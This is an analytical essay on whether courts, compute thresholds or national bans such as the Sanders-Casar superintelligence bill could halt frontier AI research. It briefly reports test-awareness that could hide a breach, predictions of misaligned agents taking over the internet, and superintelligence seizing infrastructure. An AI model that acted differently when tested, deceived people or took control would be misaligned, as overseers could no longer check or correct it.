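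Judges also can't check the physics, and most of the experts who could check it had a professional interest in the collider. Johnson therefore suggests that judges examine how people concluded that the collider was safe. A judge could ask whether the underlying theory was shaky, whether the scientists might have made mistakes, whether they had been too quick to trust reassuring answers, and whether money or loyalty had biased them. Physicists had changed their main safety argument for the collider over the years as new theories undermined the old ones.

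*Probing the Improbable*, by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2010), shows why such questions matter even when the official estimate is tiny. Let *r* be the risk if the safety argument is sound, *e* the chance that the argument is flawed, and *q* the risk if it is flawed. The total risk is (1 − *e*)*r* + *eq*. If *r* is one in a billion, *e* is one in 10,000 and *q* is one in 1,000, the total is about one in ten million. That is a hundred times the official estimate, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

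Judges are better equipped to apply Johnson's method than to evaluate particle physics, and the method resembles what Sirica did in *Heckler*. But it doesn't define how much risk is too much. It also might not distinguish a reckless company from a careful one, because nearly every AI developer would look biased when assessing models it profits from. And a plaintiff would still have to identify a law that the defendant had probably broken.

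### Could a court stop a training run?

Citizens who asked a federal judge in California to stop a private company from starting its next training run would have trouble finding a statute to sue under. The National Environmental Policy Act covers only federal actions, and Sirica concluded that it probably did not apply to companies that voluntarily let NIH review their experiments, because they took no federal money for the research and NIH had no authority over them. A developer that shares its models with the government under the executive order of June 2026 is in a similar position. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act leave enforcement to state officials, and neither requires a company to get permission to train.

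These plaintiffs would find it easier than Wagner did to show a threat. Physicists overwhelmingly said the collider was safe, whereas the heads of leading AI companies have publicly warned that their own technology could cause a catastrophe. The plaintiffs could quote Amodei's prediction about misaligned agents taking over the internet. But they would have to show that the danger was imminent and came from this particular run rather than from AI in general.

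The company could also argue that stopping it would achieve nothing because competitors would carry on. That argument might not succeed. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court let a state sue over greenhouse gases from new cars even though other countries' emissions were rising, because a remedy that slowed or reduced the risk was enough. But the Court gave states special consideration, so private citizens could not count on the same treatment.

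The suit could also fail for lack of money. A judge who grants a preliminary injunction normally requires the plaintiff to post a bond, which compensates the defendant if the order turns out to be wrong. Lin set Anthropic's bond at $100. A developer with thousands of idle chips could ask for hundreds of millions of dollars, more than most advocacy groups could provide.

A state attorney general might do better with a public nuisance claim in state court, where federal standing rules do not apply. But judges are usually reluctant to stop an activity before it has hurt anyone unless there is strong evidence that it will.

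By the start of December 2026, no US court appears to have ordered a developer to stop a training run or withdraw a model. Opponents of data centers have had more success. In August 2025 a Virginia judge voided the rezoning of land for the Prince William Digital Gateway, a huge planned complex, because the county had not properly advertised its public hearings. As in *Heckler*, the plaintiffs could challenge a government decision for breaching a specific duty. But such a ruling applies to only one piece of land, and a developer can train its models in another data center.

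A licensing law like the one Amodei proposes would make training runs much easier to challenge. If a regulator had to test a model before approving further training, a plaintiff with standing could argue that the regulator had skipped the tests, and a judge could suspend the approval without deciding whether the model was dangerous. That would give courts a quick way to restrain frontier research, but it would also invite abuse. In *Heckler*, Judge George MacKinnon agreed with the outcome but warned of "delaying tactics by those who fear and oppose scientific progress". With AI, some of the delay might also come from rival developers, who don't oppose progress but would profit from every month the approval was suspended. After *Sherley*, a rival might find it easier to establish standing than a citizen who feared extinction.

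## What a national ban on AI research would prohibit

Judges stopped research in *Heckler* and *Sherley* because a statute gave them something definite to enforce. A national ban would also have to be definite, and "AI research" is too loose a phrase because it covers both a company training a frontier model and a student testing an idea on a laptop. Legislators would have to name something that officials can recognize.

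| What the ban names | What it catches | What escapes | How officials might notice a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A capability, such as superintelligence | Any system that has it, however the developer made it | Weaker systems that are steps toward it | Tests, usually after training |
| An input, such as training compute above a threshold | Large training runs, dangerous or not | Capable models that need less compute | Chip purchases, electricity use and data center records |
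| An activity, such as research on training methods | Experiments and papers of any size | Work that people keep secret or describe as something else | Publications, whistleblowers and inspections |
| A facility, such as a data center | New buildings, whatever their owners do in them | Training in existing buildings | Building permits, power connections and satellite images |

A ban on a capability directly prohibits what people fear, and a developer can't get around it by finding a cheaper way to train. But nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists, so a company might break the law before anyone, including the company itself, could tell. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, which could let a breach go unnoticed for longer.

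A compute threshold avoids this problem because a developer can calculate the number of operations in advance. At 40 percent efficiency, 10,000 chips that each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would take about a month to reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The chips and their cooling would draw roughly 14 megawatts, more than 10,000 American homes use, which would be hard to hide from an electricity company. But a data center that runs a finished model for customers uses power in much the same way, so an inspector would need the operator's records to know what the chips were doing. A developer might also stay under the threshold by dividing the training into several runs, unless the law counts them together, as California's SB 53 does.

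A ban on research into training methods would apply to ideas before anyone used them to build a model. It would also need the most intrusive enforcement, because the evidence of a breach might be a page of mathematics.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced S. 5493 on September 23, 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced H.R. 10538 the next day. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily halt work above a compute threshold. It defines superintelligence as a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

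The ban would cover acquiring and distributing a superintelligence as well as developing and deploying one, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. An American company therefore could not buy a copy of one built by a foreign laboratory.

The sponsors narrowed their definition before introducing the bill. In their September 3 summary, Sanders and Casar included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A chatbot that writes, translates and programs as well as a typical adult arguably already met that description. Under the definition in their later press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a system must exceed human performance across most domains.

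This is better, but officials would still have to decide which humans to compare the system with. A model might beat the average adult at most cognitive tasks years before it beat the best specialist in each field. They would also need a list of domains, and there is no standard one. The law would have to rely on its definition, because the word "superintelligence" does little by itself to identify which systems are covered. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, President Trump has ordered his administration to write "super intelligence" in government documents wherever it used to write "artificial intelligence".

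The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has these characteristics.

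The press release gives this objection some support, because the sponsors write in it that AI models can already hack into computers, create new viruses and automate research on smarter AI. Casar seems to want the bill to cover some existing abilities, since he says it would "immediately halt" the capacity of AI to develop new AI in place of humans. That makes the bill much broader than its title. Its scope would depend heavily on how officials interpret words like "deceive", which could cover a poker program that bluffs.

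Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, which is an activity, but the precursor provision concerns what a system can do. A model that writes good software can probably write software for training other models, even if no one uses it for that. Amodei's proposed waiting period is narrower because it restricts only how a company uses its model.

### The pause and the new department

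The temporary halt would start immediately and apply to systems at or above 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The Standard reported that until the halt ended, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that was not yet public. Models already on the market could apparently stay there. But unless the bill makes an exception, a company that found a dangerous flaw in one of these models could not retrain it to fix the problem. The company would have to add an outside filter or withdraw the model.

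The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A president could therefore make the pause permanent by leaving posts empty, or end it soon by filling them quickly and approving weak rules. "Fully staffed" is also an odd test, since most government departments have vacancies at any given time.

After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit a plan before developing a system and get approval before releasing one. The department could also order the owner of a dangerous system to disconnect it from the internet, change it or disable it.

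People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders and Casar compare this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. A company could forfeit intellectual property and other assets, or face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve.

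Recklessness usually means that someone knew of a serious risk and ignored it. It would be fairly easy to prove under the compute threshold, because a developer knows how many chips it is using. Proving it under the ban on superintelligence would be much harder, because an executive could say, perhaps sincerely, that nobody expected the model to be so capable.

The bill would require the new department and the State Department to seek international agreements, but the domestic ban would apply even if every negotiation failed. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory pause at home without such an agreement.

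Both bills were still in committee after the November elections and will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original House sponsor, wants the new Democratic majorities to take them up on their first day. Supporters include a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). But Trump told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", so he would presumably veto the bill. Some advocates of regulation also have reservations. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but asked for "a more measured approach".

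An earlier Senate bill in the same Congress, S. 2938, would set the threshold for advanced AI ten times as high. According to CongressDocket, a website that summarizes legislation, the bill covers systems trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the Secretary of Energy could replace that definition only with Congress's approval. Its definition of superintelligence also includes the ability to operate autonomously for long periods, which the Sanders and Casar definition leaves out, so a system could meet one definition but not the other.

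### The UK bill

*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported in September that British lawmakers have a bill with a similar aim. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes a supporter who told colleagues that a superintelligence developed in the UK would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres, under no one's command". The supporter argued that a sovereign country cannot allow anyone to build one because it could seize control of critical infrastructure.

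This argument gives the UK a reason to act even if other countries do not. A British ban would remove the risk from British developers, which has some value, but the country would still be exposed to the risk from foreign ones. A superintelligence in a foreign data center could attack British infrastructure over the internet, and British police would have no means of switching it off.

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence and supports the bill, said it was working with legislators elsewhere on similar bans. In the UK, the government controls most of the timetable in the House of Commons, so a bill without its support rarely becomes law. Parliament can pass an urgent bill within days if the government backs it.

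### How a compute threshold ages

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. The US bill would halt work on models trained with half that much compute, even though GPT-4 was more than three years old when the sponsors introduced the bill. By June 2025, Epoch had identified more than 30 models above the bill's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, including many that nobody would call superintelligent.

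Over time, it would also miss more of the capable ones, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, a model that needs 10<sup>25</sup> operations today will need 10<sup>25</sup>/*g*<sup>*t*</sup> after *t* years. The table gives the results for two values of *g*, along with the time the training would take on 1,000 chips, again at 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and 40 percent efficiency.

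| | Efficiency improves 3 times a year | Efficiency improves 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10<sup>25</sup> operations, 289 days | 10<sup>25</sup> operations, 289 days |
| In one year | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, 96 days | 1.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, 48 days |
| In two years | 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, 32 days | 2.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, 8 days |

After two years, a developer could train an equally capable model with one-ninth of the compute, or one thirty-sixth at the faster rate. Both training runs would fall well below the original threshold.

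These rates are very uncertain. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement per year. Its range of five to fourteen months corresponds to yearly improvements of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the past gains came from methods that help large models much more than small ones. If that remains true, someone with 1,000 chips would benefit less than the table implies.

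The harm from a model falling below the threshold also depends on whether its abilities are still dangerous by then. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, four years of progress would reduce the compute needed to match GPT-4 from 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to about 2.5 × 10<sup>23</sup>. Few people now want to ban models as capable as GPT-4, so missing them does little harm. Missing a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would be far more serious, because that ability remains dangerous however many people have it.

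The bill's yearly adjustment can offset steady gains in efficiency. If efficiency tripled in a year, the department's secretary could cut the threshold to a third of its previous level. Between adjustments, developers could gain at most a factor of three from the outdated threshold, or six at the faster rate of improvement.

But each cut to the threshold would bring more people under the law. At 10<sup>25</sup> operations, officials mostly have to watch large companies, while at 2.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> they would also have to watch anyone who could rent 1,000 chips for eight days, including many universities and start-ups. A cut can't undo training that was legal at the time or recall published weights. A secretary who disliked the pause could also use the same power to raise the threshold until hardly any model was covered.

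### Four hard cases

The permanent ban would probably not apply to a system that outperforms every human mathematician but is mediocre at everything else. Such a system would not exceed humans in most domains, and proving theorems does not involve planning to destroy humanity. The phrase "domains or tasks" leaves some doubt, because officials could divide mathematics into hundreds of tasks. If the developer had used 10<sup>25</sup> operations, however, the pause would stop work on the system, even though it might be among the safer and more useful models. A ban on a capability handles this case better than a compute threshold does.

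Suppose a researcher publishes a much better training method without training a large model. The bill would have no system to prohibit, yet the paper may do more to bring superintelligence closer than any single training run. A paper has had this kind of effect before, on less powerful AI. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), by Vaswani and colleagues at Google, introduced the transformer, the design from which most of today's language models descend. Training the larger version of their model took about 2.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations, less than 1/400,000 of the bill's threshold. Only a ban on the research itself would have stopped it, and few officials in 2017 would have recognized the paper's importance.

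A developer can also train a small model on the output of a larger one, a method called distillation. Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of learned values in the model and *D* is the number of tokens, or short pieces of text, in the training data. A model with 20 billion values trained on 2 trillion tokens would need 2.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. This is well below the threshold, but the small model would still gain some of the larger one's abilities.

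In its 2025 guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission tried to deal with this by counting the compute a developer uses to generate training data. Generating text takes about 2 × *N* × *D* operations, so if the larger model had 500 billion values, producing the 2 trillion tokens would add 2 × 10<sup>24</sup>, and the total would still be less than a quarter of 10<sup>25</sup>. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 was more direct. It treated a distilled copy of a frontier model as a frontier model if the copy cost more than $5 million to make. Regulators would still have to find out where the training data came from, which is difficult because the internet is full of text from AI models.

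The last case is a model that its developer runs for longer instead of training more. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) estimated in *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* that developers could often save about nine tenths of the training compute by using ten to a hundred times as much compute on each answer. A model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations might then perform like one trained with 10<sup>25</sup>, but the threshold counts only training compute. The ban on superintelligence could in principle cover such a model, but whether it exceeded human performance would depend on how much compute its user devoted to a question. A test that used little compute might therefore clear a model that would fail a test that used more. The department could require tests at several levels of compute, though a company with more money than the department could always exceed the highest level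 tested.

### Why data center moratoria are not research bans

Six months before the superintelligence bill, Sanders introduced S. 4214, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which he announced with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. The bill would stop the construction or upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation that expressly ended the moratorium, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. Congress has not passed such legislation, so the moratorium could last as long as a ban. The sponsors may see that as an advantage, because it would give the industry a strong reason to want a law.

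Data centers are the easiest of the four targets to see, but stopping their construction would not prohibit any research. Developers could keep training models in their existing ones. A data center with 100,000 of the chips in the earlier examples could perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about three days, and xAI built one with that many chips in 2024. A national moratorium on construction would gradually make computing power scarcer, which would slow frontier research somewhat. But frontier developers can probably outbid most other users, so hospitals and small companies might have to cut back first.

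The local votes of November 2026 were even further from a research ban. Voters across the United States decided about 45 measures on data centers and passed about 33 restrictive ones. As Landes points out, they were mainly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. A town that rejects a data center for these reasons might not object to the same building 200 miles away. The votes are good evidence that people dislike living near data centers, but hardly any evidence of what they think about frontier research.

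### Is AI research protected speech?

In the United States, a ban could also conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech. A law that made it a crime to publish a method for training AI, for example, would punish people for the content of their writing. Courts usually uphold such a law only if it serves a compelling aim in the least restrictive way, and they are even more reluctant to forbid a publication in advance. The government did obtain an order blocking publication in *Progressive*, but that case concerned the design of a hydrogen bomb. In the Bernstein encryption case, judges extended the protection of speech to computer source code.

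A developer could try to stretch this argument to cover training itself. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court said that the "creation and dissemination of information are speech", and training creates information in the form of a model's weights.

The usual reply is that running a large computation is conduct, even if the result is information. Similarly, a journalist's right to publish what is in a company's files does not include a right to break into its office to read them. *United States v. O'Brien* (1968) provides the test for laws that restrict conduct and incidentally affect expression. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who burned his draft card in protest, because the law served an important aim unrelated to suppressing his opinion and went no further than that aim required. A compute threshold fits this test well because it applies to a model that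 forecasts the weather as much as to one that writes political essays.

The reply is weaker for the papers and smaller experiments that a ban on training methods would cover. A researcher who describes a new method on a blog is clearly engaging in speech, and Congress would want to stop her because readers might understand and use what she wrote. Legislators could ban large computations and leave papers alone, which would make the law much easier to defend. But researchers would then keep publishing the efficiency improvements that make a compute threshold outdated.

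Publishing a model's weights falls between speech and conduct. Hardly anyone can read the weights, and people download them to run the model. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order forbidding a website to post it, because the order targeted what the program did. A court could treat weights the same way. It might be less willing to uphold a law that singled out models for the content of their output, for instance because they are good at political persuasion.

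British legislators would have more freedom to ban research. The Human Rights Act 1998 protects expression but allows restrictions that are necessary for national security and certain other purposes. If a British court decided that a research ban restricted expression more than necessary, it could declare the statute incompatible with human rights, but the ban would stay in force until Parliament or ministers changed it.

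## Whether AI research would continue abroad

Even if a US ban survived every court challenge, it would bind only the people and companies within reach of US law. Research that stops in one country may continue in another or move there, an effect called displacement. Critics of national bans argue that displacement makes a ban futile, because somebody will build the technology anyway, and harmful, because the builder will be a rival or a less careful developer. A ban could be futile without being harmful, for instance if foreign developers were just as careful as American ones.

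### Where the argument comes from

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, combined the two conclusions in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). He predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would probably arrive between 2005 and 2030, and that progress toward it would continue even if every government understood and feared the danger. He argued that each advance in automation brings such a large economic or military advantage that "forbidding such things merely assures that someone else will get them first".

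Vinge thought competition would keep AI research going even if every government wanted it to stop. This is stronger than the claim that bans would fail because there is no world government. He didn't explain where a group that defied every government would get its computers, which is a serious gap now that frontier training takes thousands of specialized chips.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, was more hopeful. In an essay for Wired (2000), he proposed that people relinquish the most dangerous work in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, even though this meant giving up some kinds of knowledge. His main evidence that this could work was that the US had unilaterally stopped developing biological weapons. Such weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy for others to copy, so Americans were safer if nobody did the original work. The same reasoning applies fairly well to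 AI, since a stolen model costs almost nothing to copy. Joy admitted that inspectors would have trouble telling forbidden work from legitimate work in fields that are mainly commercial.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000) that abandoning broad areas of technology would only push them underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on the expertise. But he accepted what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a proposed guideline against building machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. He and Joy therefore disagreed mainly about how much to give up. A ban on superintelligence alone is closer to the narrow limits Kurzweil accepted than a ban on all research into training methods would be. His warning about driving work underground applies better to technology that people can develop in a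 college laboratory than to technology that needs a data center with its own power supply.

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known advocates of a worldwide halt, classified strategies by how many people have to cooperate. He considered a strategy unworkable if it fails when even a small group refuses to join. Strategies that need only a majority, for instance of voters or countries, could succeed in his view, but only with many years of effort. He thought it was usually more realistic to look for something that one well-funded group could do by itself.

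Whether everyone must take part in a halt to AI research depends on what the research requires. If a few people with ordinary computers could build superintelligence, one small group could defeat the halt. If building it takes a hundred thousand advanced chips, only the countries that have them need to stop. Delaying superintelligence may require even fewer participants, because a halt can slow progress even if someone continues.

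The argument that AI research would continue abroad entered the policy debate in 2023, after the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter. It called on laboratories to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. That April, John Villasenor objected in Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* that a US moratorium would have no force in other countries. He expected companies there to keep investing and the United States to lose expertise and jobs to them.

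In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, a study for the R Street Institute, Thierer (2023) called bans and pauses futile because many countries would never agree to give up AI capabilities while their adversaries were advancing. He therefore argued that the United States should make sure it has the same capabilities as its adversaries. His prediction concerns whether countries would agree to stop together more than what they would do if the United States had already stopped.

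Both men also thought AI research would be hard to control because what it requires is easy to obtain. Villasenor described data and computing power as "readily accessible". That is true of AI in general but much less true of the most advanced systems. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, five American companies held about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

### Are there capable developers elsewhere?

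China has capable AI developers, and some of them want to build superintelligence. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, which sets out ControlAI's position, Leahy and Alfour point out that the Chinese internet company Alibaba openly pursues it.

China has far less computing power than the United States. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72 percent of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18 percent for all other countries.

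Other measures of China's share differ somewhat. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but this figure excludes smuggled chips and foreign data centers that Chinese companies rent. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at around 11 percent measured by electrical power, and assumes a rise to around 15 percent by 2031. Measuring by power probably overstates China's share, because less efficient chips use more electricity for the same work.

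Even a small share of China's AI chips could reach the US bill's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations within days. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. That implies a total of about 2 million, although the estimate for smuggled chips alone ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, like the chips in the earlier examples. At the 40 percent efficiency assumed there, one twentieth of the total, or about 100,000 chips, could reach the threshold in about three days.

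Matching the largest American projects would be much harder. Huawei's data center in Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Chinese developers also have less money. The AI revenue of the country's six leading AI firms is about a tenth that of OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

Chinese models are nevertheless fairly close to the best American ones. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts them "several months or more" behind. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the lag since 2023 had averaged seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. A few months earlier, it had estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about three months behind the best models of any kind. Neither estimate covers most of 2026, and a lag in months is hard to measure because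 a model can match another on published tests and still do worse in real work. But capable developers clearly exist outside the United States.

### Would they continue at the same speed?

A steady lag means the followers are moving as fast as the leader. Chinese developers have roughly matched the leader's pace using about a seventh of the computing power located in the United States. But they may have managed this only because they were following, since it is easier to reproduce something when someone else has shown that it works.

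The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reports that Anthropic attributes China's success to smuggled chips, access to American computing power through foreign data centers, and distillation of American models. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and wants tighter export controls, so it has a reason to emphasize these causes. Chinese laboratories have also done original work, particularly on training models with fewer chips.

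A US ban would not necessarily remove any of these advantages, but the government has considerable power over chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot obtain foreign memory chips. It also predicts that Huawei's chips will trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. Chinese developers could still train models on these chips, but they would pay more for the same result. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* also describes the software they would use as bug-prone and poorly documented.

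The government has not always used this power. In December 2025, the Trump administration announced plans to let Nvidia sell China its H200, the most powerful AI chip the United States had ever approved for sale there, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Current rules also generally allow Chinese companies to rent computing power in other countries, according to Epoch AI. Enforcement is imperfect too. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling.

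An American ban could make chips easier to get abroad. If American developers had to stop large training runs, they would need fewer new chips, and Nvidia would look for other customers. Unless Congress tightened export controls at the same time, as Sanders and Casar propose, the ban might speed up foreign research.

Papers and model outputs, by contrast, would become less useful over time without further intervention. Leahy and Alfour complain that American companies publish important techniques and sell access to models that Chinese developers then distill. Under a ban, foreign developers could keep learning from the last American models until they caught up, but then they would have to make new discoveries themselves. This would probably slow them down, though nobody knows by how much.

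### Would researchers and capital move?

AI researchers already move between countries. Leahy and Alfour mention that Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, is starting an AI company in France, and that several former employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have joined Chinese technology companies or co-founded start-ups in China. These moves happened without a ban, so they show that researchers can leave but not how many would leave under one. Many would have family, visa or political reasons to stay. Past limits on stem cell research are a better guide to how scientists respond to a restriction.

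Computing power is harder to move. Most of the world's AI chips are in American data centers, and their owners would have to comply with export rules to ship them abroad. They could build new data centers in a country such as the United Arab Emirates, but would need power, permits and more chips. The ban might still apply to the foreign data centers of a company that stayed in the United States. The US government can also restrict its citizens' work abroad. In 2022, it required Americans to get a license to support advanced chipmaking in China.

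Investors might react more slowly than researchers, because under the Sanders and Casar bill American companies could apparently still sell the models they had already released. But once foreign models were clearly better, customers would have a reason to switch, and their payments would help fund more foreign research. A ban could slow foreign developers at first by depriving them of new American models to copy, but this added revenue could later speed them up.

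### How long a national ban would delay progress

A simple model combines these factors. Suppose the United States leads its rivals by *L* months and would need *D* more months to reach some dangerous level of AI. If it stops, its rivals have to cover *L* + *D* months of progress. If they work at a fraction *s* of the former American pace, they will reach that level in (*L* + *D*)/*s* months, so the ban delays it by (*L* + *D*)/*s* − *D* months. The table uses *L* = 6 and *D* = 12.

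| Rivals' pace (*s*) | Months until someone reaches the target | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 24 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 36 | 24 |
| 0.25 | 72 | 60 |

If the rivals match the earlier American pace, the delay equals the American lead, however distant the target is. If they are slower, the delay grows with the distance to the target. At half the American pace, they would be 48 months late in reaching a target 36 months ahead.

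It may be more realistic to assume that the rivals catch up at full speed, by learning from American models, and then continue at half speed. They would need 6 months to catch up and 24 more to reach the target, so the ban would delay reaching it by 18 months.

With these numbers, the model implies that a ban would make the target arrive sooner only if the rivals worked more than one and a half times as fast as the Americans had. That seems unlikely while they have so much less computing power, but it is not impossible if many American researchers and chips move abroad.

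By this measure, a ban in a country that isn't ahead causes no delay, because the leader carries on. A British ban would hardly delay superintelligence, except to the extent that Google DeepMind's researchers in London contribute to the frontier. A joint ban by the United States and China might cause a much longer delay. If the next country were 18 months behind the United States and worked at a quarter of the American pace, it would take ten years to reach a target the United States would have reached in one. Those figures are invented, but the next country would almost certainly be further behind than China is now, and probably slower.

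The model leaves out how rivals would respond. A government that saw the Americans stop might put more money into its own program because it could now win. Or it might stop too, because the American decision convinced it of the danger or because it no longer feared losing. In that case the delay could be much longer than any in the table. The model also assumes a constant pace, although AI that helps with AI research could greatly speed up the final months of progress. And it treats all developers as equally dangerous, so it cannot show whether 18 months without a Chinese superintelligence are better than 12 months without an American one.

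A delay would also achieve little unless researchers spent it on safety. Amodei's remark that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk depends on their doing so. The Sanders and Casar bill would let researchers study models that are already public, but its ban on modifying large systems could stop some of the experiments they would want to do.

### Why the answer depends on beliefs

Whether a country should stop depends partly on what its government believes about superintelligence. Suppose two countries could each continue or stop. Winning the race is worth 10 to the winner and costs the loser 10. If both continue, each has an even chance of winning. But there is also a chance *r* that superintelligence ruins everyone, whoever builds it, and in that case each country loses 100. One country's expected results are:

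| | If the rival stops | If the rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | −10 − 90*r* |
| Continue | 10 − 110*r* | −100*r* |

Suppose a government puts the chance of ruin at 1 percent. If its rival stops, continuing is worth 8.9 and stopping is worth 0. If its rival continues, continuing is worth −1 and stopping is worth −10.9. The government should therefore continue either way, and so should its rival if it has the same beliefs. Each then expects to lose 1, although neither would lose anything if both stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Vinge and Thierer seem to have this situation in mind.

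The answer changes once the chance of ruin exceeds one in eleven, or about 9 percent. At 20 percent, a country that continues alone should expect to lose 12, so it does better to stop if its rival stops. If the rival continues, however, the country should expect to lose 28 by stopping and only 20 by continuing. This is an assurance game, in which each country does best to stop if the other stops too.

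With these payoffs, a country does better to stop if the chance that its rival will stop exceeds (1 − *r*)/(10*r*), where *r* is the chance of ruin. That threshold is 40 percent when *r* is 20 percent, and 10 percent when *r* is 50 percent. People who are very worried about superintelligence can therefore reasonably support a ban even if they think China will probably continue.

This calculation assumes that two attempts are no more dangerous than one. If each country's attempt had an independent 20 percent chance of ruining everyone, two attempts would have a 36 percent chance. A country would then do better to stop even if it knew its rival would continue, because its expected loss would be 28 if it stopped and 36 if it continued. A second attempt might instead reduce the danger, if a careful country's AI could protect people from a careless country's AI, and the argument for continuing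 would then be stronger than the table suggests.

All the payoffs are invented, and real governments may not think this way. A government might also care more about staying in office than about a danger ten years away. But the example shows why people who agree about China's chips and models can still disagree about a ban.

### Should one country stop alone?

Amodei gives three reasons why he considers a pause infeasible and undesirable: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they could not. Only the first reason concerns research shifting abroad. Writing about competition with China, Anthropic argues that democracies have to lead because the countries that lead in AI can shape the rules for its use.

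Amodei's argument is most persuasive if several countries will build powerful AI whatever the United States does. In that case, how developers build it matters more than whether any one developer takes part, and a ban would remove some of the more careful ones. He also expects well-built AI to be among the best defenses against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. He thinks a leading company can improve its competitors' behavior. When people choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

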